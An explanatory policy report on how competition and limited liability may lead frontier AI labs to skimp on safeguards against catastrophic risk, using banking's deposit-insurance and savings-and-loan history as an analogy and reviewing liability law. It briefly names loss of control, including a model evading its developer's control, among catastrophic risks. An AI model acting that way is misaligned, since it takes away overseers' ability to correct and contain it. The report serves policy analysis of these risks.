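# Competitive Pressure to Underprice Catastrophic Risk in Frontier AI

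## What does it mean to underprice a catastrophic risk?

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models and compete for many of the same customers. Their products could, in rare cases, do enormous damage to people who never bought them. A lab that would pay for only part of that damage has less reason than the rest of society to spend money on preventing it, and a lab that spends less can charge less. It might therefore win customers because other people would bear the worst losses it causes. Banks once did something similar when governments insured their depositors too cheaply.

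A seller underprices a catastrophic risk when the price of its product leaves out part of the product's expected harm because someone else will bear that part. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a $1,000 loss has an expected harm of $10.

### Losses that the company does not bear

A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. A chemical plant that runs safely for thirty years and then explodes carried a tail risk throughout, though its accounts never showed it. An externality is a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, like factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Because the neighbours have no part in the sale, nothing in it makes the price include the cost of the smoke to them.

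Courts can partly correct this by making the factory pay damages. But under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they invested. Someone who puts $1,000 into a company that goes bankrupt owing millions loses the $1,000 but not their house. The victims can claim the company's assets, but any damages beyond that go unpaid.

A person or company that can't pay the full damages a court could order is "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because the most they can lose either way is $30,000.

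In Shavell's model, a potential injurer spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. An injurer who cares only about average outcomes and whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. Because this injurer can lose only *y*, each dollar of care saves them less, so they spend less on it. Shavell proves that when injurers must pay for any harm they cause, whether or not they were careless, those with few enough assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

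The cap also distorts the decision to take up a dangerous activity. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build a plant that society would be better off without, and then run it with too little care.

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss, as when a driver with full theft insurance stops locking the car. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that judgment-proofness is moral hazard, with the public in the insurer's place. But the public is in a weaker position than an insurer, which collects a premium and can require the driver to lock the car.

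### Which catastrophes

Three kinds of event dominate the discussion of catastrophic AI risk: large cyberattacks, help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes mandatory testing for all three in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and also for automated AI research that could speed them up. He considers the cyber risk already present and expects biological risks to follow, perhaps soon.

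The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws a similar boundary, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the kinds of conduct the act covers, including a model giving expert-level help with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or crimes without meaningful human intervention, and evading its developer's control.

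A billion dollars is a low threshold for this report's purposes, since a large company could pay that much and survive. The underpricing Shavell describes begins when the loss exceeds what the lab can pay. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion in costs to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic. A company able to pay $100 billion could cover most of Katrina's damage but well under 1% of the pandemic's cost.

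A lab's incentive to reduce a risk also depends on who would be harmed. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that harm a product's customers from accidents that harm third parties. Customers avoid a model that invents facts, so a lab that fixes the fault gains business. But someone who dies in an epidemic that a stranger started with a chatbot's help could not have avoided the harm by choosing a different product. Trout adds that tail risks are so rare and uncertain that work on reducing them brings no reliable competitive edge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, make the same point more generally, writing that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so the cost of developing a product understates its cost to society.

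### Two labs and one safeguard

The following example is illustrative. Its numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real lab's risk or wealth.

Two labs sell equally good models, and each earns $40 billion a year in revenue. Each model has a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 trillion loss to outsiders. A safeguard costing $2 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. Either lab can lose at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt and any remaining damages go unpaid. Only one lab buys the safeguard.

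| Per year | Careful lab | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | $2 billion | nothing |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.5% | 1% |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damages the lab pays | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected harm the lab does not pay for | $4.5 billion | $9 billion |

The safeguard costs $2 billion and reduces expected harm by $5 billion, so it is well worthwhile for society. But it reduces the lab's own expected damages by only $0.5 billion, so a lab that considers only its owners' money declines to buy it.

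The rival saves the $2 billion a year that the careful lab spends, which is 5% of revenue. It can charge $95 where the careful lab charges $100 and still show the same profit in any year without a catastrophe. Deducting the extra $0.5 billion of expected damages would reduce its true advantage to 3.75%, but the rival doesn't pay those damages unless a catastrophe happens. Customers save $2 billion a year, while outsiders, who were not consulted, take on another $4.5 billion of expected harm for which nobody will compensate them.

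Halving a 1% risk saves a lab 0.5% of whatever it can lose, so a lab would need $400 billion at stake to recover the safeguard's $2 billion cost and buy it unprompted. That threshold depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a lab that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident follows. Shavell shows that this strengthens the incentive to take care, because care removes the whole liability instead of making it less likely. If courts would reliably treat this safeguard as proper care, the threshold would drop to $200 billion. A lab with $100 billion at stake would still decline, because the safeguard would save it only $1 billion in expected damages.

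The last row of the table shows that the careful lab underprices too. Its customers pay nothing towards $4.5 billion of expected harm, which is about 11% of its revenue, compared with 22.5% for the rival. One worthwhile safeguard narrows the gap between price and full cost but doesn't close it, so both labs may sell more of a dangerous product than they would if they had to pay the full cost.

### Price, speed and capability

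The rival need not take its advantage as a lower price. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, described three "alignment taxes" in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Making a model behave as intended may worsen its performance, raise its development cost, or delay its arrival on the market. A lab that avoids one of these taxes gains the corresponding advantage.

Price is the clearest case, and Amodei gives a real example in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. His company, Anthropic, uses classifiers, programs that detect and block model output related to biological weapons. In some of its models they account for close to 5% of the cost of running the model for users. (This is a share of running costs, not of revenue like the 5% above.) Some other companies use such classifiers and some do not, and Amodei fears that companies will remove them to save money.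 He calls this a negative externalities problem that no single company can solve voluntarily. Anthropic would benefit from a rule that made its rivals pay the same cost, which is a reason for some caution about his argument but little reason to doubt the cost itself. Leike thought that where customers can switch products easily, a company could lose many of them by being even 10% more expensive.

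The advantage can also be an earlier release. Suppose the safeguard is two months of extra testing, and the new model would earn an additional $1 billion in profit each month it is on sale. Waiting costs the same $2 billion. The rival that skips the tests charges the normal price and releases its model two months earlier. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

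The rival can instead offer a more capable product, for example by spending the $2 billion on computing power or dropping a filter that sometimes refuses legitimate requests. Leike points to DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with conservative restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and found more users, although Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

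Some safety work doesn't hurt a lab commercially. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to the raw models of similar size, so the safety "tax" was negative. Competition will lead labs to do that kind of work without outside intervention. The problem is precautions whose benefits go mainly to people outside the market.

### Honest optimism

A lab may skip a safeguard because its managers sincerely believe the danger is small. Suppose they put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.2% and think the safeguard would halve it. By their estimate, the safeguard costs $2 billion and prevents $1 billion of expected harm. They would reject it even if the lab had $1 trillion and they expected it to compensate every victim in full.

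One test is whether the lab would act differently if it had to bear the whole loss itself. If it would, it is underpricing the risk in the sense used here. If not, its decision rests on its beliefs, which may be wrong. In the example, the decision depends on whether the yearly chance of catastrophe is above or below 0.4%, and experience would be slow to show which. A decade without a catastrophe has a probability of about 90% if the yearly chance is 1%, and about 98% if it is 0.2%.

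Informed people do disagree this widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI causes an extinction-level event, while a tenth of respondents said 25% or more. Those figures concern AI as a whole and not one lab in one year, but with estimates this far apart, a low one can easily be sincere. On biological weapons, Amodei concedes some force to the objection that the disturbed individuals who would gain most from a chatbot's help may lack the patience for a process lasting months. He thinks this protection is too flimsy to rely on. Someone could weigh the same facts and reach a different conclusion without considering who would bear the harm.

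The distinction matters for the remedy, even though the careful lab loses customers either way. Putting more of a lab's money at stake changes the calculation for managers who know the risk and expect others to bear it. It has much less effect on managers who think there is almost nothing to lose. Trout counts overconfidence among the founders of young companies as a separate distortion, and doubts that judgment-proofness is the most important distortion in this industry.

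### Risks worth taking

Society also knowingly accepts some tail risks. Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which can kill many people but which few would give up, and notes that safety rules can reduce a product's benefits. Under Shavell's condition, an activity is worth undertaking if its benefit exceeds the expected loss that remains once the injurer takes the efficient level of care.

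Suppose the careful lab's models are worth $30 billion a year more to users and owners than they cost to build, run and safeguard. The remaining expected harm is $5 billion, so society gains $25 billion on average. By this reasoning, the release is justified despite the chance of a trillion-dollar loss. The lab would also be justified in turning down a further safeguard that cost $6 billion and prevented $4 billion of expected harm.

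The rival's models would leave society $25 billion better off with the safeguard than if it had released nothing, but only $22 billion better off without it. The lower figure is the models' $32 billion value minus $10 billion of expected harm. The rival can similarly argue that releasing them without the safeguard is better than releasing nothing, but the right comparison is with releasing the same models with the safeguard. The benefits of AI are a good reason to sell the product, but not to leave out a precaution that prevents more harm than it costs.

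These calculations treat a 0.5% chance of losing $1 trillion as equivalent to a certain loss of $5 billion. Shavell's benchmark permits this because it assumes an ideal arrangement in which everyone who dislikes risk is fully insured against it. But nobody can fully insure a society against a pandemic, and money cannot compensate the dead. For losses of that kind, expected harm understates the value of prevention, so a safeguard that narrowly fails a test based on expected harm may still be worth adopting.

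## How did banks profit from risks that others bore?

Banks are the best-documented case of companies underpricing a risk. For half a century, the United States government charged careful and reckless banks the same rate to insure their deposits, and it kept records of what it charged and what it eventually paid. A reckless bank could use the money it saved to win customers, much as the rival lab in the earlier example could charge $95 instead of $100. Because banks attract savers by paying interest, underpricing in banking tends to appear as an unusually high interest rate on savings.

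### A bank with $5 of its own money

Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans, using $95 from depositors and $5 from its owners. The owners' $5 is the bank's capital. Capital is a source of funding, not a reserve of cash in a vault, and the bank has lent it out along with the deposits. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) defines the value of capital as the difference between what a bank's assets are worth and what the bank owes. If $3 of the loans go bad, the assets fall to $97 and the owners' stake shrinks to $2. The depositors are still owed $95, and they would lose money only if losses exceeded the full $5 of capital.

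Borrowers take years to repay their loans, so no bank can repay all its depositors at once. When depositors suspect trouble, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do, and a run like this can bring down a sound bank. Governments insure deposits to prevent runs. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has done this since the 1930s, up to a limit per depositor, in return for a premium from the banks. But depositors who know they will get their money back have little reason to care what the bank does with it.

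The bank's owners can take advantage of this. Suppose they choose between prudent loans that will be worth $101 at the end of the year and a gamble that will be worth either $112 or $86, with equal chances. (The example leaves out interest, and its numbers are illustrative.)

| | Prudent loans | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the assets | $101 | $99 |
| Average left for the owners after repaying $95 | $6 | $8.50 |
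| Average loss to the insurer | nothing | $4.50 |

The gamble wastes $2 on average, yet the owners gain $2.50 by taking it. They keep the whole $17 surplus if it succeeds, and if it fails they lose only their stake while the insurer finds the missing $9. Shavell's injurer with too few assets is in the same position. (Many American bank shareholders once faced double liability, which could cost them their stake and as much again, and in this example it would make the two choices equally attractive.)

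A premium could correct the incentive if it rose with the risk. Charging the gambler $4.50 and the prudent bank nothing would leave the owners with $4 from the gamble and $6 from the prudent loans. A flat premium of $1 would instead reduce both returns equally, so the gamble would remain more profitable. It would also make careful banks pay towards the losses of reckless ones.

Several American states set up their own deposit insurance in the early twentieth century, while banks elsewhere remained uninsured. Some of those states passed their laws in the same year but started the insurance in different years, which helps to separate the effects of insurance from those of a regional boom or slump. The Cato Institute's *Stealing Deposits* summarises research that uses these differences and concludes that insurance made the banking system riskier, because it removed the discipline that depositors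 had imposed.

### What the guarantee is worth

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, priced this guarantee as a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price. Someone with the right to sell a house for $300,000 can still get that amount if its market value drops to $200,000. Deposit insurance gives a bank's owners a similar right, since they can hand over assets worth $86 and have the insurer settle debts of $95. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* explains that Merton showed how to calculate the cost of the insurance with the Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to price options.

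The value of the guarantee per dollar of deposits is

Φ(h₂) − (1/d) Φ(h₁),

where h₁ = (ln d − τ/2) / √τ and h₂ = h₁ + √τ.

Here *d* is deposits divided by assets, and *τ* is the variance of the return on the assets over the insured period. For a one-year period, *τ* is the square of the yearly volatility, which measures how widely the assets' value swings. Φ(h) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *h*. The first term is the chance, adjusted for the price of risk, that the bank ends the period owing more than it has. The insurer must then pay out a dollar for each dollar of deposits. The second term subtracts the value of the assets the insurer takes over.

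For a bank with $95 of deposits per $100 of assets and 5% volatility, *τ* is 0.0025, h₁ is about −1.05 and h₂ about −1.00. The first term is then 0.158 and the second 0.154, so the guarantee is worth about 0.4 cents per dollar of deposits. The same calculation gives these fair premiums for other banks.

| Fair yearly premium per $100 of deposits | 5% volatility | 10% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits are 95% of assets | $0.41 | $1.99 |
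| Deposits are 90% of assets | $0.03 | $0.79 |

Doubling the volatility of the thinly funded bank's assets makes its guarantee, originally worth 41 cents, almost five times as valuable. If the bank's capital also doubles, from 5% to 10% of assets, the guarantee is worth 79 cents, still nearly twice its original value. A bank can therefore more than offset a higher capital requirement by choosing riskier assets.

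From 1935 to 1989 the FDIC charged at most 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits, and in 30 of those years rebates cut the actual charge by more than half. At 8.3 cents, the safest bank in the table pays about 5 cents too much, while the riskiest pays about $1.90 too little. The riskiest bank could therefore offer savers a rate 1.5 percentage points higher than it otherwise would and still keep part of the subsidy. Real banks differ from these four, and their volatility is hard to observe, which makes it hard to charge them the right premium. A bank knows more about its loans than the insurer does and can change them after it has paid.

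### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits from savers and lent the money as fixed-rate home mortgages. A federal fund, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, insured their depositors. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay savers more while their existing mortgages kept earning the old, lower rates. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* records that thrifts lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Their tangible capital fell from 5.3% of assets to 0.5% over two years. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent.

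A national commission later estimated that closing those thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the insurance fund had only $6.3 billion. Many officials also believed the losses existed only on paper and would disappear once interest rates fell, so the government let the insolvent thrifts stay open.

Their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, relaxed the capital rules to make this possible. It cut the minimum from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and to 3% in January 1982. New thrifts could hold even less, and one that started with $2 million of capital could grow to $1.3 billion in assets within a year. Under changed accounting rules, a healthy thrift that took over a failed one with $80,000 of assets and $100,000 of deposits could record the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill. By the end of 1983, 67% of the capital that the industry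 counted toward its requirement was goodwill, which could not absorb losses.

Owners with no capital left have the strongest reason to gamble. If the $100 bank owed its depositors the full $100, prudent loans would earn its owners $1 and the gamble would earn them $6 on average. Economists call this "gambling on resurrection."

Gambling on a large scale required deposits, and two changes made them easier to attract. In 1980 Congress raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per depositor. The government also abolished Regulation Q, which had capped interest rates on deposits. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, count its abolition among the main regulatory changes that preceded the crisis. A saver could now put $100,000 wherever the rate was highest and ignore the institution's condition. Thrift assets grew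 from $686 billion in 1982 to $1,068 billion in 1985, while tangible capital stayed below 1% of assets.

A sound competitor then had to either match the higher rate and earn less on all its business, or hold its rate and lose deposits. A bank that normally earns two percentage points more on its loans than it pays its depositors loses half that margin if it has to pay one point more. Gan (2004) links the crisis to this process, in which freer competition leads institutions to bid up deposit rates and so reduces their expected future profits. Careful institutions were paying more for their funds partly because insolvent ones could borrow on the government's credit.

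The Bank Board's examiners were poorly equipped to stop this. They earned $24,775 on average in 1984, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC, and they regularly lost experienced colleagues to the thrifts they examined. Until 1987, they had no authority to make a thrift set money aside promptly for its bad loans.

The Philadelphia Fed's *Closing Troubled Financial Institutions* (1990) reports that the insurance fund had a deficit of $75 billion by the end of 1988. Between 1986 and 1995, the authorities closed or otherwise resolved 1,043 thrifts with $519 billion in assets, according to Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*. The FDIC's history puts the eventual cost at about $160 billion, more than six times the estimated cost of closing the insolvent thrifts in 1983.

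The gap between those two figures roughly indicates the cost of delay, but reckless lending did not cause all of it. Property prices slumped in some regions, and interest rates had made many thrifts insolvent before they had much chance to gamble. According to Econlib, an economics reference site, taxpayers had paid $124 billion by the end of 2004, and healthy thrifts and commercial banks had paid about another $30 billion through special charges. Careful institutions thus helped pay for the clean-up after already losing deposits or profits to their reckless rivals.

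### Why the trouble took fifty years to arrive

Flat-rate deposit insurance had been in place since the 1930s without a disaster on this scale. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that banks did not exploit it by gambling sooner because they had too much to lose. For decades the law restricted who could open a bank and where, which made a banking licence valuable. Its franchise value (Keeley's term is "charter value") is what the owners' future profits are worth today, and they lose it if the bank fails. As competition increased, franchise values fell, and gambling became more attractive.

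The working-paper version, Keeley (1988), tested this on 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley estimated franchise value by comparing the market value of each company's assets with their value in its accounts. If investors value a company at more than its accounts show, they presumably expect it to earn more than a normal return.

Furlong and Kwan (2006), in *Sources of Bank Charter Value*, report that in Keeley's data this ratio fell sharply during the 1970s and recovered only partly by the mid-1980s. It tended to fall when states let banks open more in-state branches, but admitting out-of-state banks had no statistically significant effect. Keeley also found that companies with higher ratios held more capital for their size and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that those depositors considered them safer.

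Later data show a similar pattern. *Banks with something to lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) used balance sheets and share returns from 1986 to 1994 and found that banks with high franchise value held more capital and took less risk in their portfolios.

Good management might give a bank both high profits and low risk, and Furlong and Kwan find that efficiency strongly raises franchise value. The link between franchise value and caution is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. The result on branching laws is more persuasive because legislatures, not individual banks, changed those laws, though it would be stronger if opening state borders had also had an effect. Carletti and Hartmann (2002) survey the wider literature and conclude that the supposed trade-off between competition and stability does not generally hold. Keeley's account fits the American experience of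 the 1970s and 1980s well, but more competition does not always produce more risk.

### Capital at risk and franchise value

A capital requirement makes a bank fund a minimum share of its assets with its owners' money. In the $100 bank example, raising capital from $5 to $10 removes the advantage of gambling. The bank now owes depositors only $90, so prudent loans leave the owners with $11. The gamble leaves them with $22 or nothing, which is also $11 on average. With more than $10 of capital, they do better by being prudent. Much of the appeal of a capital requirement is that it discourages gambling without inspectors having to read loan files.

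Franchise value can discourage gambling just as capital does. If future profits are worth $4 to the owners, a failed gamble costs them that $4 as well as their capital, so $6 of capital is enough to make the two choices equal. Each dollar of franchise value replaces a dollar of capital. If competition wipes out the $4, a $6 capital requirement is no longer enough.

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz build these two forces into a model of banks that compete for insured deposits year after year. A bank stays prudent as long as

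π_G − π_P ≤ (1 − θ) δV_P.

The left side is the extra profit that gambling brings this year. On the right, 1 − θ is the chance that the gamble fails, and δV_P is the franchise value the bank would then lose, which is the discounted value of its future profits. Fierce competition shrinks the right side. In a sufficiently competitive market without regulation, the only equilibrium in which all banks behave alike is one where they hold no capital and gamble.

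A capital requirement has two opposing effects in this model. The owners lose more of their own money if a gamble fails, which encourages prudence. But capital costs a bank more than deposits do, so the requirement also lowers its future profits, which reduces the franchise value that was keeping it prudent. Hellmann and colleagues show that the second effect can be larger if the owners are farsighted enough.

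Suppose each extra dollar of capital costs the owners of the $100 bank 4 cents a year forever. If they discount the future at 5% a year, that cost is worth 80 cents today. This is less than the extra dollar they have at risk, so the bank becomes slightly more cautious. At a discount rate of 3%, the same cost is worth $1.33, so the owners have less to lose than before. The example assumes that the bank bears the whole cost. If all banks face the requirement and respond by paying depositors less, franchise value falls less.

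In the model, a bank that plans to gamble expects to earn more on each extra dollar of deposits than a prudent bank does, so it can offer savers a slightly higher rate and draw deposits away from prudent rivals. To prevent this, a regulator must set the requirement higher than would be necessary if deposits didn't move between banks. A high enough requirement stops the gambling in the model, but it makes banks hold more of an expensive kind of funding than they would need under better rules.

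Hellmann and colleagues instead favour combining a lower capital requirement with a ceiling on deposit rates. The ceiling stops banks from outbidding each other for customers, which preserves their franchise value. They acknowledge that such ceilings worked imperfectly in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s. Banks that could not offer more interest competed with free toasters and extra branches, which used up part of the profit that the ceiling was supposed to protect. Savers can also now move their money to investment funds, which deposit ceilings do not cover.

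The model makes capital requirements look more effective than they are because it assumes that the regulator sees at the end of each period which banks are insolvent and closes them at once. Capital and franchise value restrain owners only if owners lose them when the bank fails. During the thrift crisis, the regulator knew of hundreds of insolvent institutions and left them open, so their owners kept the franchise and could gamble again.

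### The Basel accords

Banks in different countries compete for the same borrowers, so a country that raises its capital requirement alone puts its own banks at a disadvantage. American regulators faced this problem in the 1980s, when bank failures rose sharply, along with the insurance fund's costs. According to the FRBSF Weekly Letter's *Regulating Bank Capital* (1987), the regulators had already raised capital requirements and were coordinating with the Bank of England on new proposals to tie capital to risk.

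In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on a common standard for bank capital. One of its aims was a "level playing field" for international competition. Hellmann and colleagues point out that banks in countries with stiffer competition or more opportunities to gamble need a higher capital requirement to stay prudent, so a uniform rule will be too lax in some places or too strict in others.

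The accord set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. A risk weight is a multiplier that raises the requirement for riskier assets. An ordinary business loan had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed $8 of capital to lend $100. Most home mortgages had a weight of 50%, so a $100 loan required $4. Bonds issued by the governments of rich countries had a weight of zero.

Risk weights are necessary because, if every asset needs the same capital, a bank can raise its expected profit by swapping safe assets for risky ones without holding more capital. Merton's table shows how much that is worth to the bank's owners. But a small number of weights cannot capture every difference in risk. Among assets with the same weight, the bank still gains by choosing the one with the highest return, which is often the one whose risk the weight understates.

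The most notorious example was mortgage-backed securities, which pay out from large pools of home loans. Before 2008, rating agencies judged many of them extremely safe, and American rules gave the top-rated ones a weight of 20%. A bank that exchanged $100 of mortgages for $100 of these securities could cut its required capital from $4 to $1.60, even though both depended on home loans being repaid. The Congressional Research Service notes that banks held the securities partly because they offered a higher expected return than other assets with the same weight. The securities then lost far more than anyone had planned for. Banks could do all this without breaking a rule, and the weights encouraged them to hold the assets that later helped cause the crisis.

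Regulators have since relied more on a second measure, the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. It limits the damage when a risk weight is wrong. But if the leverage ratio requires a bank to hold more capital than the risk-weighted ratio does, the bank can again take more risk without extra capital, until the risk-weighted requirement becomes the higher of the two. Each rule compensates for the other's faults, and a bank responds mainly to whichever requires more capital.

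### Did more capital make banks safer?

More capital lets a bank survive larger losses. An $8 loss would wipe out a bank with $5 of capital but not one with $10. It is much less certain whether capital requirements also make bankers choose safer loans, which is the effect that matters for moral hazard.

The record of bank failures is consistent with a benefit from higher capital requirements. The Congressional Research Service counts 489 American bank failures from 2008 to 2013, and concludes that capital requirements before the crisis were too low, or that regulation as a whole was too weak. After regulators tightened the rules under a new agreement, Basel III, only 19 banks failed from 2018 to 2026. But the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from capital. The first period includes the worst recession since the 1930s, and in the later period large banks also faced annual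 stress tests, in which regulators estimate how each bank would fare in a severe downturn.

Three of those 19 failures, all in 2023, were among the largest in American history. The first, Silicon Valley Bank, had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and under the rules it could leave most of those losses out of its official capital. Forty years earlier, thrifts had also lost money on long-term assets when rates rose, and their regulator had allowed them to report capital they no longer had. In both cases, capital ratios overstated how much loss the institutions could absorb.

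Research is divided on whether holding more capital leads bankers to take less risk. Demsetz and colleagues found that banks with more capital also took less risk, but those banks had good reasons to want both, so the finding does not show how a reluctant bank would behave if a regulator forced it to raise capital. Hellmann and colleagues cite three theoretical papers in which a capital requirement can lead a bank to choose a riskier portfolio. The evidence that capital absorbs losses is stronger than the evidence that it discourages recklessness.

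The cost is disputed too. As a rough illustration, suppose shareholders expect a return of 10% and depositors accept 3%. For every $100 of assets, replacing $5 of deposits with capital would then cost a bank 35 cents a year. If borrowers paid all of it, loan rates would rise by about a third of a percentage point.

Even that may be too high, because shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return. Part of the cost to the bank is also not a cost to society. When a bank relies less on insured deposits, it loses some of its subsidy from the insurer, and the public gains that amount. Models often assume that a bank can issue new shares at no cost. *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997) shows that under this assumption, regulators could eliminate the moral hazard at no cost by making banks back insured deposits only with safe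 assets, an arrangement known as narrow banking. Regulators face hard choices because raising capital is costly in practice.

Banks and their critics draw opposite conclusions. The Congressional Research Service observes that a bank funded entirely by its owners would never fail, but if all banks had to be funded this way, they might lend too little, and business would move to lenders that face no such requirement. Where banks have very little capital, a higher requirement could increase lending over time by making banks more stable. Studies disagree about the best level between these extremes because they make different assumptions about how often crises happen, how much they cost and how expensive capital is.

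### The American proposals of March 2026

The United States is now moving towards lower capital requirements. On 19 March 2026 its three federal bank regulators proposed more than 1,800 pages of changes. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Federal Reserve's board approved them by six votes to one, with Michael Barr dissenting.

The regulators estimate that the changes, together with revisions to the stress tests, would reduce the core capital required of the largest banks by 4.8%, of other banks with more than $100 billion in assets by 5.3%, and of smaller banks by between 7% and 8%. These are percentages of the existing requirement, so if one of the largest banks must now hold $10 of core capital per $100 of risk-weighted assets, it would have to hold about $9.52.

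Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that the changes would match requirements more closely to actual risk and reduce the incentive to move mortgage and business lending to companies outside the regulated banking system. If lending moves to companies that hold less capital, a strict rule for banks may reduce risk in the financial system less than it appears to.

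The proposals are stricter than the present rules in one respect. They would require more banks to count unrealised losses on certain bonds against their capital, phased in over five years. This addresses the weakness that Silicon Valley Bank's failure exposed.

Other parts would lower capital requirements. A large bank could apply a weight of 65% instead of 100% to loans to companies that its internal system rates as sound, if that system meets set standards. At a ratio of 8%, this would cut the capital behind a $100 loan from $8 to $5.20. The minimum weight on securitised loans, a category that includes mortgage-backed securities, would fall from 20% to 15%.

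The public had until 18 June to comment. In mid-July the Congressional Research Service still listed the changes as proposals, but regulators had by then finished separate rules lowering leverage requirements for the very largest banks and small community banks.

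## Who would pay if a frontier model caused a catastrophe?

Victims of an AI catastrophe would have to sue, and any money would come from insurers, the companies involved or the state. Frontier labs have no equivalent of the American deposit insurer, which usually pays a failed bank's insured depositors within days.

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to write software that shuts down the power grid in several American states for two weeks in winter. Patients die when hospital generators fail, pipes freeze and burst, and shops and factories lose sales. The harm comes to $125 billion, roughly the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

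### What victims must prove

Most of these victims would sue for negligence. In American law they must show that the lab owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their injury. Causation is hard to prove when a criminal used the model to do the harm. Courts often hold that a third party's deliberate crime relieves the defendant of liability, unless the defendant should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it. A lab that tests whether its models can help with cyberattacks would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

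The lab could also argue that the attackers would have succeeded without its model, because a rival's model would have given the same help. Victims would need records of what the attackers typed and what the model answered. The lab may have those records if it runs the model on its own servers, but there may be none if the attackers downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers.

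Even a victim who proves all this may recover nothing, because American courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A family whose pipes burst can claim for damage to the house, but a shop that only lost two weeks of sales usually can't recover that money. This rule would exclude much of the harm from a large catastrophe. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion, nearly half of it lost output.

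If $75 billion of a $125 billion harm is lost income that victims cannot recover, and they have an even chance of proving their claims for the rest, the lab's expected damages are $25 billion, a fifth of the harm. Even a lab that could pay any judgment may therefore take too little care.

Strict product liability is easier on victims, who need to prove a defect but not carelessness. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but only insofar as they concerned the app's design. Her son used the app, so the case does not settle what a lab owes to people who don't use its products. Since January 2026, defendants in California cannot escape liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, which matters most for accidents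 involving loss of control.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. A court may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so the shop's lost sales would still go uncompensated.

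### Who else could be liable

Although the criminals are the most obviously guilty, they are the least likely to pay, so victims would look for solvent defendants, such as the company that built an application on the lab's model, the utility that left its control systems exposed, and the lab itself. In some American states, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of several responsible defendants, which gives victims a reason to sue the richest. Other states limit each defendant to its own share of the blame, so the criminals' share goes unpaid.

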